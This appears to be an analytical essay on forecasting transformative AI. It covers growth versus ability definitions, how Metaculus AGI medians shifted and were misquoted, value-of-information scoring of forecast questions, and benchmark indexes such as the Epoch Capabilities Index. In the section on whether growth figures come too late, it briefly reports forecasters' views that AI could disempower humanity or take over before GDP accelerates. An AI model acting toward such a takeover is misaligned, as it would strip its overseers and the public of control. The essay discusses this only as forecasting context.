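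Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) had a median of about 425,000 in February 2025, presumably in terawatt-hours, which would be more than double current consumption. If all the growth came in the five years after AGI, it would average about 19% a year. The top quarter of the forecast starts at 1.65 million, which would mean 56% a year. With only 19 forecasters, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some took the possibility of very rapid growth in energy use seriously.

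Barnett himself was much more confident in 2023, with a median of 2045 for meeting any of his three conditions. A commenter objected that his model estimates when developers could train a transformative system and seems to assume that 30% growth will follow. Barnett agreed he hadn't discussed this step, but said his final estimate allowed for delays such as high costs and regulation.

### What economists expect

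Economists see an even wider gap between ability and growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists gave a 47% chance of moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can finish five-day coding tasks and run semi-autonomous laboratories. They gave a 14% chance of rapid progress, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

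The economists still expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, close to the 2.4% growth in 2025 reported in the researchers' summary, which Marginal Revolution quotes in *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). But they did expect AI to have some effect. Typical forecasts by governments and companies are lower, at 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, partly because the population is aging, according to the abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

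Even in the rapid scenario, which includes those chief executives and robots, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%. An extra percentage point is a lot by historical standards. The computer boom of the late 1990s raised the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) by about 0.6 points. AI in the rapid scenario would come close to meeting most ability definitions of transformative AI, yet these economists gave it well under a 10% chance of meeting the 30% growth threshold.

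Economists attributed this to slow adoption, shortages of chips and energy, aging populations and trade wars. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That record is reasonable evidence about ordinary technologies, but no past economy could manufacture workers. News of faster AI progress since February would probably lead them to raise the 14%, but it gives them less reason to raise the 3.5%, which is already conditional on fast AI progress.

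### Can anyone check an ability that nobody uses?

Davidson concedes that his measures of ability are "mostly not straightforwardly measurable". Researchers could give AI a sample of real tasks from every occupation, have professionals grade the results and weight them by wages. This would show whether AI can do the tasks, but someone would have to try reorganizing a hospital around AI to find out whether the hospital could do it within a year and make money from it.

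An ability definition is meant to count work that AI could do even if nobody has bought AI to do it yet, so sales can understate ability. Davidson used sales as a substitute in 2023. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $0.5 trillion a year, and the market for AI was at most $100 billion, so he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1%. By the same reasoning, even the $110 billion that Cotra forecast for the end of 2026 would imply less than 1%. That seems too low, since by Anthropic's own measure Claude was already leading a quarter of the company's research work in August 2026.

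An ability definition can't resolve a question as cleanly as a growth figure can, but it can still be useful because a panel of experts could agree on the extreme cases. If AI passed a broad trial in every occupation at a tenth of the cost of human labor, few people would insist on waiting for the GDP figures before calling it transformative.

### Would growth come too late?

The commenter who praised the energy question also said that anyone can verify growth figures and that they come out every year, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. But growth will probably lag behind the most advanced abilities, which may carry the most risk. Kokotajlo goes further and argues that AI could take over before GDP accelerates at all.

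The lag could be serious. Davidson's median guess in 2023 was that AI would take three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, and he thought that by then it would very likely be able to disempower humanity permanently if it tried. If growth figures lag ability by three years, the effects of the 20% milestone would show up in those figures just as AI reached 100%.

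Paul Christiano is more hopeful that growth will give some warning. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss. History offers some support for gradual acceleration, since no doubling in Davidson's table of world output since 1100 happened more than 2.7 times as fast as the one before it. But Davidson's best guess is that AI will bring a couple of doublings that are each three or four times as fast as the one before, and he gives more than a 20% chance to one that is over eight times as fast.

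Question writers could get an earlier signal by lowering the threshold. Davidson suggests 5% growth as a sign that something very unusual is happening, since the world's five-year average last exceeded it in 1974. A lower threshold would also cause more false alarms, because a recovery from a pandemic or a war could push growth above 5% for a year. Even a late signal is useful to a finance ministry predicting tax revenue, because the ministry cares about growth itself. But even 5% growth would probably come too late to help someone decide whether a new model is safe to release.

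## How community forecasts of AGI were read

Metaculus shows a single median date near the top of the page for each of its two AGI questions. This makes the forecasts easy to quote, and journalists, investors and people planning their careers have done so, often presenting the median as the date when AGI will arrive.

### The medians since 2020

The figures below come from saved copies of Metaculus's pages and from people who recorded the medians at the time. One blogger started a log in New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). Others commented on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022).

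| Date | Weakly general question | General question | AI news shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | opened that month | GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | mid-2057 | – |
| April 12, 2022 | 2036 | – | Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 |
| April 21, 2022 | January 2032 | – | – |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 | Gato |
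| September 2022 | – | July 2043 | – |
| December 9, 2022 | October 2027 | – | ChatGPT |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | GPT-4 |
| Winter 2024–25 | May 2027 | April 2030 | o3 |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 | July 2033 | Claude Opus 4 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | olympiad gold, perfect ICPC score |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Claude Mythos Preview |

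In the year to spring 2023, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved earlier by almost 17 years, and the one for general AI by about 25 years. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the median for weakly general AI is now 20 months later than it was in spring 2023, and the median for general AI is only 11 months earlier.

The medians were also volatile. On April 19, 2022, New Savanna recorded a move from November to June 2032 in under three hours. That spring, one forecaster gave the general median an 80% chance of falling by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance of rising by five years. Both happened within about a year.

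Metaculus users did not foresee how much the site's best forecasters would shorten their AGI timelines. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), users predicted the date those forecasters would give for AGI. The question closed on April 26, 2022, with a median of May 2035. Nine weeks later, the top forecasters' date was June 2030.

### What caused the fall

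Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) connected the April drop with the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper suggesting that developers had been training models inefficiently. The median had gone from about 20 years away to about 10. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, found so large a drop odd because he could think of four or five equally exciting advances in the previous decade. Many of the forecasters read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had just announced that he was extremely pessimistic about surviving AI, so Alexander worried that they were copying each other's alarm.

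The number of forecasters had also risen, from 284 to 354 in a month. Basil Halperin pointed this out in the comments on Leong's post, and asked whether old forecasters had changed their minds or new ones had arrived with earlier dates. If nobody had changed their mind and all 70 newcomers had given early dates, the unweighted median would have moved to the old group's 38th percentile. Recent forecasts got extra weight, so the newcomers' actual effect could have been larger.

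In May 2022, DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus users for changing their forecasts so much in response. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with him in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), because Gato only combined components researchers had already published.

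David Johnston, who was forecasting on the question, replied that this was why it mattered. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system. If no one did, the question would stay open long after AI could have met its criteria. Gato removed most of that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. That change could be justified even if Kokotajlo was right that Gato revealed little about AI's abilities.

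### Why the dates stopped falling

The median date moved later partly because time passed without the question resolving. Suppose forecasters think the question has a 29% chance of resolving yes in any given year. The median is then two years away, since 0.71² ≈ 0.5. If a year passes without a resolution and they still think the chance is 29% a year, the median is still two years away, so the date moves a year later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. The median for the weakly general AI question followed roughly this pattern, at 2.4 years away in December 2024 and 2.1 years away in March 2026.

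The forecasts for Montezuma's Revenge show the same thing on a smaller scale. In December 2024, Metaculus users expected AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes by July 2025. Their median forecast had moved to January 2026 by May 2025 and to April 2026 by November. A forecaster who thinks AI could do this soon, but sees nobody trying, will keep moving the date later.

The general median moved from April 2030 to July 2033 in about five months of 2025, which the passage of time can't explain. The number of forecasters grew from 1,499 in February to about 1,800 in October, so newcomers may again have shifted the median, this time to a later date. Some forecasters may also have thought more carefully about the robot requirement. The cause is unclear, but it probably wasn't a slowdown in AI.

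Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated AI progress. His own forecast, more optimistic than most, was that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054.

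Forecasters who followed a different proxy, METR's time horizon, moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The main reason was that the time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved six months later. The median for general AI moved nine months earlier, so Metaculus users hadn't simply ignored the news.

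### Who quoted the dates

In spring 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* presented the median forecast for the weakly general AI question as the date of "weak human-like AI". The article was more careful than its headline, since it mentioned the SAT and Montezuma's Revenge and said that a single system had to have all the skills. But it left out the Winograd schemas and changed the model Ferrari in the general AI question to "a car", which would be much harder for a robot to assemble.

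ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) includes a chart titled "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated". It shows the expected wait for a general AI system falling from 80 years (before GPT-3) to 8 years (after GPT-4). The criteria for such a system appear only in the small print under the chart.

The 80-year figure can't come from the general question, because that question opened after OpenAI announced GPT-3. According to ARK's small print, some of the chart's lines are estimates derived from a weaker benchmark, presumably the weakly general question. But that question's median was only about 30 years away in early 2020. So the chart's most dramatic number seems to be ARK's own extrapolation rather than something forecasters predicted.

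ARK also drew a line showing what would happen "if forecast error continues". It treated every revision as an error, but nobody could know in January 2024 how wrong the earlier forecasts had been, because neither question had resolved.

In March 2023, a commenter on Leong's later post also extrapolated the medians, fitting a straight line to the general question's history. The median had been falling by 5.5 years per year, and at that rate it would equal the current date on October 9, 2025. Using only the data since 2022 gave October 31, 2023. Another commenter, dsj, objected that the choice of model could determine the conclusion, and that the data also fit one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch. dsj's reading has held up much better. The method also has a problem, because forecasters who expect to give a much earlier date next year should mostly give it now.

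*When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an explainer for general readers, listed both medians as of July 2025. A critic of the explainer pointed out that Metaculus doesn't aggregate expert predictions, since anyone can sign up and forecast. Researchers also used the numbers. According to a commenter on Leong's 2023 post, Epoch AI gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23 when it combined judgment-based forecasts of AI timelines, more than it gave AI Impacts' survey of researchers.

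The blog New Savanna called the median forecast on the weakly general AI question "the apocalypse", because some people expected AGI to destroy humanity soon after it arrived. The blogger was joking and didn't worry about rogue AI, but the joke depends on equating a system that can chat, do school mathematics and play an Atari game with the AGI those people feared. Our World in Data did better by reproducing the question's full criteria.

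### Early warnings

People noticed early that community forecasts of AGI were being misread. When Ajeya Cotra took questions online about her work on AI timelines, someone cited a Metaculus date as if it were a forecast of something like transformative AI. Another reader pointed out that Metaculus's definition was considerably weaker, and the first admitted not having read it carefully. A forecaster then said that this was mostly not the reader's fault, that others had made the same mistake, and that Metaculus and its forecasters ought to make headlines match specifications.

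This is good advice but hard to follow, because far fewer people would have cared about the answer to a question with an accurate title, such as "When will one AI system pass these four tests?"

A similar argument followed when a report on climate change said that Metaculus forecasters expected AI to be better than humans at all relevant tasks in 2042. A reader asked how that followed from the question's criteria. The report's author said they had thought AGI meant this and that the question implied it. The reader answered that it depended on whether forecasters were predicting the written criteria or the question's "vibe", and suspected that they gave the criteria quite a lot of weight.

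In April 2022, Ryan Carey warned in a comment on Leong's first post that the weakly general question required a system to solve four tasks that were "already almost solved", and that solving them would fall well short of automating all human work. Leong had conceded that the criteria weren't quite what people usually mean by AGI, but thought the implications of meeting them would "surely be immense". A year later, David Mathers wrote that the tests were benchmarks that don't matter much in themselves, but that people *presume* they correlate with the transformative changes they care about. Carey and Mathers were right about the criteria, but the general models that came closest to meeting them turned out to be very important, so Leong was partly right about the implications.

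### Did forecasters predict the fine print or the title?

One check is to compare each question with its parts. Both definitions are conjunctive, so for any date:

P(all four) ≤ P(the least likely one)

The median for the whole question therefore shouldn't be earlier than the median for any component test. Metaculus has no question that exactly matches a component, but several come close:

| When | Whole question | Related question |
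|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | Weakly general: May 2027 | Montezuma's Revenge in 30 minutes: July 2025 |
| Winter 2024–25 | General: April 2030 | LEGO parity with kindergartners: September 2026 |
| October 2025 | General: June 2033 | Long, informed, adversarial Turing test: May 2029 |
| Mid to late 2026 | General: November 2030 | Robot builds a computer: August 2030 |

The last comparison uses the Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, which had only 19 forecasters. The dates in every row are in the right order, although those in the last row are only three months apart.

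This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the check can only catch a date for the whole question that is too early. Even if each of the four tests has a 90% chance of being passed by some date, the chance that all four are passed by then could be as low as 60%, since no two of the failures might ever occur together. Someone who never read the criteria and gave a late date because AGI sounds difficult would easily pass the check.

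Another comparison seems to show a contradiction. Metaculus users also forecast how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence:

| When | From the weakly general median to the general median | Forecast from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 69 months | 42.6 months |
| October 2025 | 68 months | 32.8 months |
| Second half of 2026 | 38 months | 28.1 months |

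A superintelligence could presumably pass the general question's tests, so it seems strange to expect one sooner than a system that passes them. Christopher King raised this point on Leong's 2023 post. A questioner in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?*, a discussion of career planning, was also puzzled that the dates for the weak and general questions were 11 years apart when superintelligence was supposed to follow the first AGI by about 10 months.

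It isn't necessarily a contradiction, because medians don't subtract neatly. Imagine three equally likely scenarios:

- weak AGI in 2026 and general AI in 2036
- weak AGI in 2028 and general AI in 2030
- weak AGI in 2034 and general AI in 2036

The medians are 2028 and 2036, eight years apart, but the median gap on the superintelligence question is only two years. The forecasters also differ, with 357 answering the superintelligence question and about 1,900 the general one. And a superintelligence running in a data center wouldn't resolve the general question without a robot and a model Ferrari to assemble. If forecasters had this in mind, the mismatch suggests that they read the resolution criteria closely.

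Johnston's explanation is the most direct evidence that forecasters were answering the resolution criteria rather than the title. The median forecast for the "weakly general" AI question also stayed in the future after many people had decided that GPT-4 was already more than "weak" AGI, which would be hard to explain if most forecasters were answering the title. The superforecasters who expected a system to pass four similar tests around 2060 also distinguished passing the tests from transforming the economy. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave only a 3.8% chance that by 2070 world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year.

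There is also some evidence that forecasters were answering the question's title. Metaculus lets users vote on the "key factors" behind a forecast. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki's copy of the general question showed eight, led by a war over Taiwan with 84 votes and strong US regulation with 52. None mentioned the Turing test or the Ferrari in its criteria. But the votes aren't a very serious survey, since an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna got 22 on the weakly general question.

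The regular forecasters probably relied mostly on the resolution criteria, while many of the people who quoted their forecasts read only the question's title.

### When changes in a poor proxy are informative

Gabriel Mukobi defended the forecasts in a comment on Leong's 2023 post. He agreed that nobody should just defer to them, but thought it was useful to see how the community's predictions had changed over time. The forecast for a question with a badly chosen threshold might give the wrong date but still move in the right direction when the news changes.

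In the career discussion, one skeptic doubted even this, arguing that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods and that some things can't be forecast. Another participant replied that they would stop using Metaculus as soon as they had a better source, but often didn't have one. In the record available in 2023, the community's forecasts on AI questions from a year before resolution had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than always answering 50%. But that average covers only 13 questions, and it is little help in judging the direction in which a forecast moves.

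The earlier formula shows when Mukobi's defense works. If P(yes | target) and P(yes | no target) stay the same, then:

change in P(yes) = [P(yes | target) − P(yes | no target)] × change in P(target)

With the earlier values of 0.6 and 0.1, an increase in P(target) from 30% to 40% raises the forecast only half as much, from 25% to 30%. If P(yes | target) also falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the forecast rises only to 26%.

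A change in the forecasts is therefore most informative over a short period in which the criteria, the forecasters and the chance that anyone will run the tests all stay about the same. In April 2022, the criteria and the testing arrangements probably changed little, so much of the fall must have come from existing forecasters changing their minds about AI, or from newcomers who already held the new views. Between 2023 and 2026, developers moved on to other tests, hundreds of new forecasters joined, and Metaculus revised some of the criteria, so the nearly flat medians are very weak evidence of how fast AI was improving.

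## How informative the popular questions are, and attempts to combine several proxies

A question can attract many forecasters even if its answer would hardly change what they believe about the outcome it stands for. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how much people expect to learn from popular AI questions. Others have tried to avoid the weaknesses of single questions by combining several into an index.

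### Value of information

The value of information is how far someone expects the answer to a question to move their belief about a target outcome. It is low if the answer wouldn't change their mind, and also if they are almost sure what the answer will be. In the notation used earlier, the institute's formula is:

VOI = P(yes) × KL(P(target | yes) ‖ P(target)) + P(no) × KL(P(target | no) ‖ P(target))

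KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

KL(q ‖ p) = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The most valuable question would settle the target completely. Its value is the entropy of the target, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The institute reports scores as a percentage of this maximum.

In the made-up question from the start, the target has a 30% chance and the question has a 25% chance of resolving yes. A yes raises the chance of the target to 72% and a no lowers it to 16%. The question's value is 0.25 × 0.539 + 0.75 × 0.076 = 0.192, and the maximum is 0.881, so it scores 0.192 / 0.881 = 22%. A few years later, when nobody is likely to run the test, drift has cut the same question's score by about four fifths, to 4.5%.

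### Questions from interviews and questions from platforms

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that person's estimate a lot. Question writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with full resolution criteria.

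Eight superforecasters rated all 75 at about a minute each, then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. Seven or eight of them also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Some of the scores were:

| Question | Source | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't help (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
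| AI keeps many people from voting, traveling or using their money (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (before 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| A computer passes the Kurzweil-Kapor test (before 2030) | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity (before 2040) | Platforms | 0.14% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods a year by itself (by 2030) | Interviews | 0.02% |
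| AI movies, the Manifold question with the most traders | Platforms | 0.00% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2031 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10).

The Kurzweil-Kapor wager scored badly because a win for the computer would have multiplied the superforecasters' estimates of extinction by only about 1.1. They did consider the result uncertain, giving the computer a 43% chance of winning.

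A single rater could change these scores a lot. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, but would raise it to 10% if AI shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, which they thought had a 0.5% chance of happening. Half of the extinction risk they saw (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005) therefore involved this event, and the question scored 25% of the maximum on their forecasts. Its average score from the other seven raters was about 0.5% of the maximum. If the eighth had agreed with them, the interview questions due by 2030 would have been roughly six times as informative as the popular ones, instead of nine. The top question in the table also ranks first because of one rater's strong opinion, and it had failed the one-minute screening before the researchers reinstated it.

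The comparison also favored the interview questions. The researchers had kept most of them because they did well in the first round, which used some of the same raters. They chose the platform questions for their popularity, and nobody had written those to predict extinction. McCaslin and colleagues note that popular questions are often about things people find important in themselves. For example, a film studio might learn a lot from the question about AI movies.

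Extinction is also a difficult target for this. The superforecasters' average estimate was 0.25%, and people have little practice distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2%, a twofold difference. Many of the superforecasters at first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their other answers. By early 2024, two had raised their estimates about fourfold.

A separate group of 11 experts, who put the risk at 17% on average, valued some questions very differently from the superforecasters. Human-machine parity scored 4.19% among the experts, thirty times its score among superforecasters, but the Kurzweil-Kapor wager scored only 0.15%. We can therefore be fairly confident that neither group would learn much about extinction from the wager, but much less confident in the exact ratio of nine.

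All these scores measure what people *expect* to learn. The first test will come around 2030, when the earliest questions resolve and the raters can see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted. The researchers also suspected that such complicated questions would be less fun to forecast. Ten of the questions have been on Metaculus since August 2024 as *Conditional Trees: AI Risk*.

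### Choosing and weighting the parts of an index

Even the best question in the study would leave the superforecasters with more than 90% of their uncertainty, so asking several makes sense. The researchers had seven superforecasters consider all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. Their estimate of extinction would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. This method accounts for overlap between questions, but 20 questions would have more than a million combinations. Indexes avoid this problem by giving each part a weight.

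The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried this in 2020. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, started from three scenarios for 2025, such as a booming AI industry amid growing tension between the US and China. They broke each scenario into predictors and chose statistics to represent each one. Forecasters predicted the statistics, and CSET calculated how far each forecast departed from the past trend:

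trend departure = (forecast − projection of the past trend) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

Forecasters expected US-China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below its trend. Dividing that by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives trade a score of 0.9 toward rising tension. A fall in Chinese O visas, which are for people with extraordinary ability, scored 1.1, unfavorable opinion of China 0.5, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace 0. The simple average of the four scores is 0.6. If trade gets half the weight and incursions a tenth, the average is 0.8. Page and colleagues didn't go on to combine the predictors into one number per scenario, because there were so few that doing so would have magnified any mistakes in choosing and weighting the parts.

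Metaculus lets whoever creates an index choose the weights of its questions. In *Announcing Indexes*, Hickman (2025) says that the weights can come from a formal measure or be completely "vibes-based", and that the index has a scale from −100 to 100. Hickman also describes a workshop that drafted an index of readiness for AGI. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before then. They tried to avoid questions that overlapped with others or whose answers they already knew, which is an informal version of value of information. Each participant then distributed ten points among the questions. Two questions tied for first place, one about laws on safety policies, audits and transparency, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents.

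The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets its weights from data. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, meaning that the best models don't already get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability C to its expected score on a test:

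expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

D is the test's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model should score 50%, and α is how steeply scores rise around that point. A computer estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together from the published scores. The capability scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI is steeper. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

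### When a part wears out

Simple averages work poorly when a component drops out or stops changing. If Japan stopped publishing figures on airspace incursions, CSET's measure of tension would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, even though nothing had happened between the US and China. In a Metaculus index, resolved questions stay at their final values, so the index gradually changes from a forecast into a record of outcomes, and later news can move it only through the questions that are still open.

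The ECI handles this much better. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, but an old benchmark can still be useful after that. If some models were tested on both the old benchmark and a newer one, their scores link the two, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI's index still needs a steady supply of hard tests. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. If scores on a test rise with capability as steeply as they did on the original ARC-AGI, going from 98% to 99.9% corresponds to about 14 points on the index, as much as going from 18% to 82%. A few faulty questions could hide a difference that large. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above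 90% on every test couldn't be rated.

New tests have the opposite problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. All the estimates are recalculated as results come in, so a model's rating can change even if nobody has retested it. A forecasting question that is settled by the ECI should therefore specify the date on which to read it.

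Evaluators stop running some tests on new models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rebuilt the index with four separate skills and added human test-takers. Human experts outscored the best models on two skills, solving abstract puzzles and answering older kinds of exam questions. But the eight tests that best define the exam skill were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90%. The human lead on exam questions is therefore over obsolete models, and today's best models might well match or beat the experts.

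### Errors that all the parts share

Averaging several tests reduces drift but doesn't remove it. If scores on one of ten equally weighted tests become 20 points too high, perhaps because its answers have leaked, the average rises by 2 points, or by 20 if the same thing happens to all ten.

The same is true of random errors. Suppose each test's error has two independent components, one of its own with a standard deviation of 10 points and one shared by all the tests with a standard deviation of 5. The typical error of an average of n tests is:

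√(5² + 10² / n)

One test would typically be off by about 11 points, 41 tests combined by 5.2, and a thousand combined by 5.0. Adding tests removes almost all of the separate errors but none of the shared one.

AI benchmarks may well share an error, because nearly all of them consist of tasks that people can specify exactly and score easily, and these are also the easiest tasks to train models on. Epoch AI accepts only tests with scores between 0 and 1, and it acknowledges that developers can make some models look more capable than they are by optimizing for particular benchmarks. Adding more tests of the same kind would not show how well AI can calm an angry customer or decide which project to abandon.

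Statistical weighting can make this worse because it gives more influence to tests whose scores fit the common pattern. If a new test measured usefulness at work and its results disagreed with those of the other 40, the method would treat much of the disagreement as noise. To address the trade-off between rigor and relevance, Karger and colleagues instead proposed a cluster of indicators that correlate only weakly with each other.

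A single number also hides differences in what test-takers are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. People and models differ much more. Most people do nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests. Definitions of AGI that average scores have the same problem. Measuring skills separately helps, but the Policy Lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and test, and had to add assumptions before its computer runs consistently produced the same four skills.

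The forecasts combined in an index can also share errors. CSET's forecasts date from October 2020, when the pandemic could have reduced both trade and visas even if relations between the US and China had not worsened. The eight questions in Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* all came from people at one workshop, so the index omits anything they all overlooked. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* raises the concern that the choice of questions in a Metaculus index on American politics could bias the result even if every forecast is accurate.

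### Comparisons with anything outside the index

Ho and colleagues found that their index explained 85% of the variation between models in METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85, using the logarithm of the time horizon). The science test GPQA Diamond explained 75% by itself, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining tests therefore seems to help. But METR's tasks, like the benchmarks, are well specified and easy to score, so part of the agreement may come from shared error. The comparison doesn't establish that the index tracks profits, jobs or scientific discoveries.

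CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* looked at 16 resolved questions, and the early results suggested that forecasters might be able to tell when a statistic would depart from its trend. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the chosen statistics add up to the right scenario. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* is the plain average of 39 probabilities. Metaculus plans to record the forecasts at the same time as surveys of political scientists, so that the two can be compared. That is a useful check on the forecasters, although the political scientists could be wrong too.

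The 2025 AI Digest survey allows a rough comparison between test scores and a real-world outcome, AI companies' revenue. Its respondents predicted the test scores much better than the revenue. An index of the five test forecasts would have looked quite accurate, since the results were on average only about 10% higher than forecast. But the revenue figure alone would have been a better guide to how fast AI was spreading through the economy than the average of the five tests. Metaculus now has an AI Diffusion Index of 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI through 2030, which should be easier to compare with what actually happens.
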